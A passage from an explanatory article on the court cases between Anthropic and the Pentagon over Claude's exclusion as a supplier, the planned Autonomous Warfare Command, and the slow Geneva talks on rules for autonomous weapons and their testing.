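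The courts have ruled on the government's penalties against Anthropic but not on whether Claude could safely select targets. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on a parallel exclusion under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

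On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

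### A new command and the Geneva talks

The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to buy and use many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to unite the services' drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a memo dated 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials plan to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

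The command's stated mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A single command could improve testing by collecting failures from every service and requiring common trials. It could also install the same flawed recognizer on thousands of drones. Its published mission description does not mention testing, though Directive 3000.09 would still apply to its weapons.

International rules are further away. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, and Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over definitions. The UN called for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed only to start drafting.

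The drafters will have to decide whether the rules depend on what a weapon is intended to do or on what tests show it does. If they adopt the Pentagon's definitions, a government could keep a poorly tested recognizer out of the strictest category by requiring an operator to select the target first.
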